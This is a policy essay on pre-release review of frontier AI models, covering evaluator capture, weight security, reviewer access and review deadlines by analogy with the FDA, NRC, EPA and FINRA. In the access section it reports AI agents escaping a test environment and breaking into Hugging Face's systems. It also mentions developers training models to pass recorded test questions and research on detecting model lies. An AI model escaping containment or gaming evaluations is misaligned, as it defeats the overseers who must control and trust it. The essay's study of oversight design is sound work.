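The FAA-style plan that Amodei published in June 2026 would have a qualified third party test large models, rather than let developers certify themselves. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

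The company's accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), is more detailed but less definite. Each developer would first test its own models and write a report on the risks at least every six months. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models, ask questions, and publish an opinion on whether the developer had judged the risk correctly. The evaluator's work would be closer to a financial auditor's than to that of an engineer who tests an aircraft. The framework does not clearly require the outside review before each release, and a review after release would be too late for published weights.

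Anthropic sets out several options for giving an agency the power to block models. The agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. One option would let the agency act only on listed failures, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials. But the agency could do nothing about a danger that a competent evaluator missed despite having enough time and access. The system would therefore depend heavily on good evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature group of them does not yet exist.

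### Who could test models now?

The obvious federal candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers. Congress gave it $10 million in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and it had a few dozen staff in 2025. That is less than a hundredth of what FINRA planned to spend in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff as of 2025. It adds a special allowance to civil service salaries and has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000.

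Private evaluators are smaller than any of the older regulators. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, is funded mainly by donations and doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations. Irregular, a security company, sells testing to developers. Both depend on developers for early access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a company now grants such access at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

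Pay is one reason the experts work for AI companies. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, while ordinary federal pay scales stop just below $200,000. Ten engineers at $1 million each would have used up CAISI's entire 2024 grant. Thomas argues that an industry-funded body could pay such salaries, and that Congress could in theory let an agency do the same but in practice never does. Congress does let the SEC and the banking regulators pay more than the usual scales, though nowhere near $1 million.

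AI expertise is concentrated in a few companies partly because researchers who want to study an unreleased frontier model have to work where the model is, and only a few companies can afford to train one. Medical expertise is less concentrated, since many of the doctors who run drug trials work outside drug companies. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, so an engineer who leaves a laboratory for a government post may be behind within a year or two.

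A regulator can catch up with companies in one respect, because it sees work from all of them. Applications to the FDA include failures that drug companies keep from each other, so its reviewers learn things no single company knows. An AI reviewer with access to every major laboratory's models would gain the same advantage. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government team might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

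### The capture argument

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank selling bonds backed by home loans paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them, and could go to a rival if it expected a lower grade. The agencies gave their highest grade to many bonds that later collapsed. Amodei's private evaluators would be similarly tempted to grade leniently if developers could choose among them. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single client. Random assignment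 seems more important, and it would be better to use it in every case.

The prospect of a job in industry can influence reviewers, as fees can. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who later became a senior FDA official, reported in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work or consult for drug companies. That alone does not show that anyone went easy on a future employer. Better evidence comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American examiners had granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In AI, people already move between government and industry in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and some of the UK institute's senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would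 also put off recruits who could earn several times as much at an AI laboratory.

A regulator can also adopt the industry's view of a problem too readily. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved, which would usually be a developer.

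FINRA's recent record worries people who fear regulatory capture. It brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). It is moving certain firms from four-year to six-year examination cycles, and it chose two outsiders with industry ties to examine its enforcement work (FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* (2026)). In March 2026 it returned $100 million to its members. None of this proves that industry money softened FINRA, because it also has fewer member firms than in 2015 and the Trump administration has pushed government regulators in the same direction.

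In a piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele argues that an industry body can be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). He fears a system that locks in a few existing companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins is more hostile to self-regulation and wants democratic oversight in which workers and civil society take part (*Fear Itself*, 2026).

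The usual reply is to give people from outside the industry a majority on the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would keep a margin of two or three. He would also let the members elect the industry governors, so that no company owned a seat. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public governors can acquire conflicts over time, a problem they call "composition drift". Instead, they would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only non-industry money would fund the standards that define "safe", and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

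Thomas would put a levy on the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would reduce any single developer's influence over reviewers, but less than it appears, because Google rents out computing power and also builds frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Separate funding for standards looks like the stronger protection, provided Congress or a foundation supplies the money every year.

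Public money brings the risk of capture by politicians. Thomas argues that a non-profit board that the President cannot remove may be more independent than a federal commission, because the Supreme Court has let the President dismiss the heads of independent agencies. What has happened at the NRC supports his argument, but the agency supervising the board would still answer to the President.

### Small and open developers

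Capture can also make a regulator too strict, if established companies use the rules to keep out competitors. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that David Sacks accuses Amodei of this. DMVs are the state offices that license American drivers, and they are notorious for their queues. Sacks argues that Anthropic is using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Axios had predicted this accusation in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* when the plan came out. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller rivals, and that he wants to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

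Anthropic's thresholds support his point about size. Its framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups and universities fall far below that. The burden would begin suddenly when a company grew past the thresholds, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes similar requirements in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. Thomas is less concerned, because the cost of taking part would be tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

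The exemption may be too generous for published weights. Suppose a company trains a model with three times the threshold amount of computing, spends $400 million a year on research and earns $100 million. The framework would not cover the company, so it could publish the weights without any outside review. A company's finances don't change how much its model could help people hack hospitals, and a company that gives its models away may never earn $500 million from them.

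Industry funding could also make the reviewer too harsh on open-weight developers. Free models take customers from companies that sell access to theirs, so a board with closed developers on it would have a commercial reason to make publication difficult. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinised and counts that as an advantage because it gives the body a reason to enforce its rules, but this is less reassuring for a rival with no vote. The Cato Institute points out that if the law required certification before deployment, a refusal could stop a company from selling its product at all. Thomas partly addresses this by giving the government supervisor, not the industry body, control of the rules for open-weight models. The supervisor could keep a register of cleared models and test them at public expense.

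The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application without lowering the standard of proof. An AI regulator could do the same for a start-up or university that wants to publish a powerful model, and pay for the review with public money or fees from larger developers.

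## How are an applicant's secrets protected?

A drug application describes how to make the drug, and a reactor application contains calculations that took years to produce. Companies submit this information because they expect the reviewer to keep it from rivals. AI companies would need to trust their reviewer in the same way, and that reviewer might also hold a copy of the weights, which a thief could start using the same day.

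### Drugs, reactors and brochures

Federal employees who leak a trade secret can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The FDA traditionally kept everything in a pending application confidential, and often would not confirm that the application existed. Once it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it publishes its reviewers' reports, which discuss the trial results in detail, but it keeps the manufacturing process secret. Drug companies can accept this disclosure partly because patents usually cover the drug, and for about five years makers of cheap copies generally can't rely on the original company's trials. AI developers have much less legal protection of this kind, so they depend more on secrecy.

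The FDA used to say little about the drugs it turned down. In July 2025 it published more than 200 refusal letters, although Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, point out that most were already public because the drugs had later won approval. In September the FDA released 89 more, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly. It blacks out trade secrets but leaves in the company's name. Its best argument for publishing the letters is a 2015 analysis by its own researchers, which found that when companies announced a refusal, they left out 85 percent of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the agency had asked for a new trial, they left that out about 40 percent of the time.

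An article on the legal site Mondaq objects that the FDA appears to break its own confidentiality rules when it publishes letters about pending drugs. The law firm Hogan Lovells knew of no company that the agency had asked to check the redactions. Such a check is worthwhile because an official may not realise which temperature in a manufacturing step is the valuable one. An AI regulator could easily add one by showing the developer a draft for a few days, without letting it rewrite the conclusions.

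The NRC presumes that its records are public. The rule is section 2.390 of its regulations, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (eCFR). A company that wants to keep something secret must mark the pages, and a senior manager must sign an affidavit explaining the specific harm that disclosure would do. The NRC can publish even a trade secret when the public's right to understand a decision outweighs the need to protect the company's competitive position. The company usually can't withdraw a document once the NRC has based a decision on it. In a contested hearing, opponents of the plant can read secret documents under a protective order that forbids them to share the contents, and the judges can close the session while the parties discuss those documents.

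Safeguards information is a separate class with stricter rules. It covers details of a plant's guards, alarms and weak points that would help an attacker. The NRC doesn't weigh the public's interest in seeing this information against the need for secrecy. Readers, even parties to a hearing, must have a background check and a need to know, and must lock the documents away. These rules protect the plant's neighbours, whereas Section 2.390 mostly protects companies from their rivals.

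FINRA has fewer secrets to protect, since firms file advertisements that they intend to show the public. An analyst sends comments to the firm, and in an egregious case FINRA tells it to stop using the material. The 2019 letters about fi360's sample reports are public only because the software company put them on its help site. FINRA is a private body, so the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, does not apply to it. The Act probably wouldn't apply to an AI reviewer modelled on FINRA either, unless Congress decided otherwise.

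### Weights, methods and findings

In a model review, the weights are the most obvious thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, explains why. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights file needs only the computing power to run it, which costs well under a cent per thousand words or so, and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which it may be possible to work out from the file. The largest models take up terabytes, so stealing one is easier to notice than stealing an email.

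A developer's methods are harder to guard because they can be very small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to training techniques and design know-how, drawing on a workshop with 20 experts. Some of the most valuable ideas could leak in an overheard phone call. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit a method, but can then use it in one model after another. The paper's main remedy is to let each person see only what the job requires. For example, a reviewer testing a model's hacking ability needs the model but seldom the full training recipe.

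The findings are also sensitive. If reviewers discover that a model can break into hospital networks, an attacker who obtains their report may learn which model to steal and how to prompt it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, whereas an AI review body soon would. They expect it to become one of the world's top espionage targets, because it would see every leading laboratory's models before release. But they don't want it to become part of the intelligence services.

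Hackers have stolen confidential information from regulators before. In 2016 they broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' results before publication, and traders made at least $4.1 million from them. In 2020 other hackers stole documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine from the European Medicines Agency and put some of them online. Stolen model weights would be easier to use than those documents, because running them would take only rented computers, while making a vaccine takes a factory.

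### Four ways to let reviewers in

| Access | What reviewers can test | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | How the model responds to questions and tasks | Use of the model until the developer closes the account |
| On the developer's premises | Internal calculations, company records and altered versions, if the developer agrees | Methods and findings that reviewers remember or write down |
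| Secure government facility | Nearly everything, including tests that use classified information | The weights of every model stored there |
| Full copy of the weights | Everything, on the reviewer's own schedule | The weights, for good |

Outside evaluators usually get hosted access, often for only days when they need weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal background information to a full view of the model's internals and comprehensive documentation. Hosted access is fairly safe for the developer, although a determined user can train a rival model on the answers. It is less safe for the reviewer, because the developer can record every test question and train the next model to pass.

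Reviewers may sometimes be able to make up for seeing less of a model's internals by asking it more questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the auditor's size, the number of questions and how much of the model's internal calculation it could see. More questions and a bigger auditor helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. These results are only a hint, because the first two tasks used small models built for the experiment and none of the three tested a dangerous ability.

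Even a reviewer who needs to examine a model's internals may not need a copy of the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so a developer can offer an interface that makes copying them hard. Reviewers could also fine-tune the model through such an interface.

Reviewers can read records and question staff on the developer's premises, without the weights leaving the site. But this also lets the developer control their access. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models. Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

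OpenAI has since invited in staff from four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months there (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and a team from Transluce will stay for six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much to allow a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

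Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose earlier in development. That is a good reason to have reviewers on site during training. It matters less for the decision to publish weights, where the main worry is what strangers will do with the finished model.

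Developers also worry that reviewers will pass their methods to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two measures under discussion: having employees watch the reviewers, and barring reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. The second would stop some leaks but prevent reviewers from comparing laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a less restrictive option, "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions.

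A secure government facility suits tests that involve weapons secrets. Staff could run the weights on machines with no internet connection, where the developer could not watch. RAND's 2024 report grades security from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that guarding a company's methods at the top two levels will require isolated, shielded rooms and government-style vetting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to turn the highest level into requirements for AI data centres. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the research group FAR.AI's site, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. If that is still roughly right, a well-built government site could protect the weights better than their owner does. But it would put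 several companies' models in one place, need its own expensive chips, and exclude experts who can't get a security clearance.

Giving a reviewer a full copy of the weights to take away allows the most thorough testing, but it has a poor security record. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company blamed an employee of one of its early customers. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights with outsiders. Most reviews could be done on the developer's machines instead, which would avoid this risk, provided the reviewer chose the tests and could run them without company staff watching.

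### Who gets to read the review?

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

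It isn't always possible to separate secret details from evidence of risk, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out. Suppose a new training method makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The developer could fairly call the method a trade secret, even though the public could fairly want to know about it. A developer that decides what to redact will tend to favour secrecy, much as drug companies left the FDA's objections out of their announcements.

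The NRC's procedure is better. The developer would have to explain the harm from each disclosure, and an official would decide whether to withhold the information. Independent experts could read the full report under a protective order and say publicly whether the shorter published version was fair. The exact prompts and fine-tuning recipes that produced dangerous behaviour would be handled more like safeguards information. The public would still learn the decision, the kinds of tests and the general results. Those might interest a spy, but developers already advertise what their models can do.

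Readers also need to know what the reviewers were not allowed to see. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. Apollo won the right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Explaining such limits reveals almost no trade secrets, so developers have little excuse for refusing to allow it. The US government has not published its own voluntary framework for AI security, although more than two dozen groups from left and right have asked it to (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

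According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a hosted model. With open weights, the developer has to fix problems before release, and delaying publication after release mainly keeps potential victims from learning about them.

### Secrets that outlast publication

The reviewer has to guard the weights as though it will refuse permission to release them. Suppose a developer submits a model in March and hopes to publish the weights in May. If someone steals the weights in April and the reviewer then refuses permission, the thief has the file that the refusal was meant to keep from the public. After a refusal, the reviewer has to keep guarding the weights for as long as the model remains dangerous. If the reviewer grants permission, the need ends on release day,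 because anyone can then download the file and, according to RAND, there is no value in securing particular copies.

The developer's methods stay partly secret. Users need the architecture to run the model, and experts can work out some of the training techniques from the weights, but the training data and the full training recipe can remain private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a technique that halves the computing power needed for training gives a lead of about eight months, or less if a rival finds it too. A reviewer could reasonably promise to keep such details secret for two or three years and let the developer argue for a longer period.

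After release, anyone can test the model and discover its general abilities, so hiding those findings would mostly hurt people who need to prepare. Hospitals, for example, should hear quickly that a free model is good at breaking into systems like theirs. If the model found a specific flaw in a hospital's software, though, the reviewer should tell the software's maker first and publish the details after a fix. Working instructions for a biological weapon could stay dangerous for decades. The reviewer also needs to protect its test questions for as long as it plans to reuse them.

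## What happens when a review runs past its deadline?

Whether an applicant can go ahead after a missed deadline matters more to it than whether the deadline is legally binding. The FDA's ten months for a drug review is only a target. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days by law to review a new industrial chemical, but if it takes a year, the company still can't make the chemical in the meantime. A reactor company would also have to wait if the NRC missed its 18-month limit, whereas a new brokerage can publish its brochure on schedule even if FINRA is late.

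### A law that reversed its default

American chemicals law is useful evidence because Congress changed what happens when a review runs late but kept the same deadline. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical. For forty years it could generally start production 90 days later, unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted to prevent it. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA must make a finding on each new chemical, and impose any restrictions that follow from it, before production starts. EPA still has 90 days, plus up to 90 more for good cause.

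Before the 2016 law, EPA made formal findings on about 20 percent of notices, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the rest from review, and those chemicals could go on the market. Michal Ilana Freedhoff helped negotiate the law and later ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. In *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff* (2026), she explains that staff sometimes felt confident about a chemical after a quick look, but at other times knew too little and ran out of time.

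Reviews have rarely met the deadline since. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) gives the figures for chemicals and for genetically engineered microbes, which the same law covers.

| Year EPA finished the review | Chemicals, within 90 days | Chemicals, over 180 days | Microbes, within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
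| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 90% | 65% |

The table leaves out reviews EPA had not finished. A tenth of the chemical notices EPA received in 2018 were still open in May 2022.

The queue has not shrunk. EPA had 564 submissions of all kinds under review in April 2025, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the number at 571 on 1 June 2026. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), published by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby group, reports that of 453 new chemicals under review in late May, 416 had passed the 90-day mark and 307 had been waiting for more than a year.

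### How much the switch explains

The switch probably explains much of the delay. EPA estimates that the switch increased its workload about fivefold, while funding for the programme stayed roughly level for the first six years. EPA told GAO that a staff shortage was the main reason it missed deadlines. In June 2022, its new chemicals division had only two human health assessors, and every review depends on their work.

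But the old rule also made EPA look faster than it was. A review ended if time ran out, so it was never late. Under that rule, some of the chemicals in today's backlog would have gone on the market before anyone had properly checked them.

EPA's reviews of microbes were mostly on time under the new rule, which suggests that a default of waiting doesn't have to cause long delays. But EPA finished only 13 to 40 of these reviews a year and cleared all but one of the microbes without restrictions, so the reviews may have been easier.

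EPA fell behind between 2021 and 2023, when it received 666 notices and closed 476, including those that companies withdrew. A rise in notices can't be the cause, because the number received fell from 450 in fiscal year 2017 to 192 in 2024.

Companies and environmental groups disagree about why EPA's reviews of new chemicals run late. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry is Scapegoating EPA for New Chemical Review Delays* (2023) blames companies that leave out information and send it later, which has made EPA redo many assessments up to five times. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, denied that missing data was the problem. He said vague terms in the law, such as "may present unreasonable risk", had led EPA to restrict most new chemicals. His own law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, describes the hearing in *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA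 Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. Both explanations could be partly right, but neither accounts for the loss of about a quarter of EPA's staff in a year, which Freedhoff reported at the same hearing.

EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. From mid-2016 to April 2025, it allowed 777 notices without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions. It issued orders blocking another 23, at least until the company supplied more information, and a court later threw out nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 466 notices. Nobody knows how many withdrew because of the wait, but delay may well have stopped more chemicals than refusal did. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. If so, a slow review also prolongs people's exposure to the older chemicals.

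In 2026 Congress considered changing the law again, but the Senate's draft didn't make clear what would happen if a review missed its deadline. Freedhoff warned that chemicals might go on sale when the review period expired, as they could before 2016. Bergeson & Campbell saw no such route in the draft, apart from a special pathway for limited uses. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress then put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached. Any law on AI review should state plainly what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

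### Thirty days for a merger

American merger control still lets a deal proceed if the reviewers don't act by the deadline. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and can close the deal if neither agency acts within a waiting period, usually 30 days. An agency that has doubts can issue a second request, which demands many more documents and extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have complied. After that, the companies can merge without the agency's approval unless it persuades a court to block the deal.

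The agencies send second requests in only about 2 percent of cases, so most companies get a quick answer and reviewers can concentrate on the deals that worry them. The system works less well when reviewers are overloaded. In August 2021, during a record surge of filings, the FTC began telling some companies by letter that their waiting period was about to end but its investigation was still open, so they could close their deals only at their own risk.

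The FTC could send such letters because it can still sue years after the waiting period ends and ask a judge to split the merged company up. Splitting it is hard once the two firms have combined their staff and computer systems. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in 2025. A late challenge to published weights would achieve even less.

### Stopping the clock

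Reviewers often need something the applicant left out, and most regimes then adjust the deadline. Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review. On day 20 the reviewer asks for the results of a missing test, and the developer sends them on day 30. If the request paused the clock, 10 days would remain and the review would end on day 40. If the clock restarted when the answer arrived, as it does after a second request, the review would end on day 60.

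A company can also agree to suspend the deadline. EPA's rules let an applicant suspend the 90-day review period, and GAO reports that EPA obtained suspensions in almost all the late cases. EPA therefore doesn't count those deadlines as missed, even when the company waited more than a year. A company has little reason to refuse, since it can't start production without a finding, and EPA can restrict a chemical if it lacks information. Merging companies similarly promise not to close a deal for some weeks, in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit.

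These arrangements are useful when a question takes time to answer, but they make official deadlines unreliable. A reviewer of AI models could publish a list of required documents and tests, start the clock when it has them all, and pause it only while the developer is answering a written question. It should report both the total days from submission to decision and the days that count towards the deadline, because a 30-day review could otherwise take three months and still be recorded as on time.

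The default also affects how quickly the developer answers the reviewer's questions. A developer wants to reply at once if the weights must stay private until the reviewer decides. But if the weights can be released when the deadline passes without a decision, a developer with something to hide would gain by replying slowly, so the clock has to stop while the reviewer waits for an answer.

### A month at the pace of AI

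Hassabis would allow a review of at most 30 days, which is short for a drug or a reactor but long for an AI model. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and four successors by late April 2026, at intervals of 28 to 56 days, or 40 on average. A reviewer who examined these models one at a time and spent 44 days on each would fall, on average, four days further behind with every release.

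Those models were hosted, but Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes its weights. It released three versions of its Kimi model between November 2025 and April 2026, about 12 weeks apart. A month-long review would take up roughly a third of each interval. That would be a significant delay for Moonshot, but reviewers would have time to finish one version before the next arrived.

The wait can also be compared with how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six when the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't release all their best models.

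Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability vary with the model and the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. The American government's testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

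A 30-day review would leave a typical leading open model about five months behind instead of four. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best models have been gaining 14 points a year, or a little over one point every 30 days. The average gap between open and closed models is eight points. A month's delay would annoy an open-weight developer but would seldom make its model obsolete.

The gap between closed and open models could also help reviewers meet their deadlines. If they test closed models as they come out, they should have several months to prepare for an open model with similar abilities, so they wouldn't have to design every test after the review began. They would still need time to see how fine-tuning changed the particular weights, and an open model might have a dangerous ability that no closed model had shown.

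### Two weeks late

Suppose a developer submits weights on 1 March, the 30-day deadline falls on 31 March, and the reviewer finishes on 14 April. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer can publish on 31 March. If the review then finds nothing wrong, users have had the model two weeks sooner. If it finds that the model can break into hospital networks, the reviewer can warn hospitals but can't recall the weights, which attackers may already be using. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

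If silence means waiting, the dangerous model stays private and the harmless one comes out two weeks late. The better default depends on how often late reviews end in refusal, how bad the prevented releases would have been and how much the wait costs. Call the chance of refusal *p*, the harm from publishing an unsafe model *H* and the cost of delaying a safe one *C*. Waiting is better on average when

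*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If one late review in 50 ends in a justified refusal, holding the model past the deadline is worthwhile only if releasing it would do more than 49 times as much harm as a two-week delay. A model that substantially helped people make biological weapons would easily exceed that threshold, but one that wrote slightly more convincing spam probably wouldn't. Late reviews are also probably more likely to end in refusal than reviews in general, because difficult cases take longer.

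That calculation favours waiting, but it assumes that a late reviewer is only two weeks late. The record on chemicals shows that a queue can grow until many applicants wait more than a year. After a year's wait, a model that began four months behind the closed frontier would be about sixteen months behind. Few people would want it by then, so the delay would effectively block the release without the reviewer having to justify a refusal.

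If silence counts as permission to release the weights, the reviewer is under more pressure to finish, but that pressure can also lead to bad decisions. Reviewers might rush, as the FDA may have done before its deadlines, or object on day 29 on weak grounds just to block the release.

### Hosted access in the meantime

When a review runs late, another compromise could be to grant permission in two steps, as in nuclear licensing. From day 30, the developer could sell access to the model as a hosted service while the weights wait for a decision. EPA's decisions give some support for partial permission. In more than half of the notices it ruled on between 2016 and 2025, EPA allowed the chemical to be made under restrictions, although it imposed them after making a finding, not because it was late.

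The permission should not be automatic if early tests have already found a grave danger. A model that gives strong help with biological weapons might be too risky even to host, or suitable only for users the developer has vetted. For other models, the reviewer could set conditions such as monitoring for abuse and barring outsiders from fine-tuning.

People who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that can't send patients' records to someone else's servers, would still have to wait. Hosting is also harder for a university group that can afford to publish a file but not to run a popular service. A cloud company could host the model for the group, and the review body could help pay if its delay had made hosting necessary.

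Once the model is available in some form, the reviewer may feel less urgency about the weights. The law would still need a way to end an overdue review. It could require the reviewer to publish its reasons for each delay, return the fee after a month, and hand the case to a separate panel after two months. American companies can already sue to make an agency issue an unreasonably delayed decision, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's useful life. A panel with two weeks to decide on the existing evidence would be quicker, and the weights would stay private until it ruled.

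## Where have governments already reviewed AI models before release?

The United States, China and Britain have examined AI models before the public could use them. American officials held models back in 2026 without publishing a standard. Chinese officials apply a published standard that mostly covers what a chatbot may say. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for dangerous abilities but can't stop a release. None of these governments has published a procedure for approving model weights before a developer posts them online.

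### Four American steps

The US government went from a voluntary scheme to a shutdown in ten days, and finished writing its rules seven weeks after that.

| Step in 2026 | Standard | Clock | Reviewer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Secret hacking tests decide which models count; no test for release | Up to 30 days | National Security Agency decides which models count | None |
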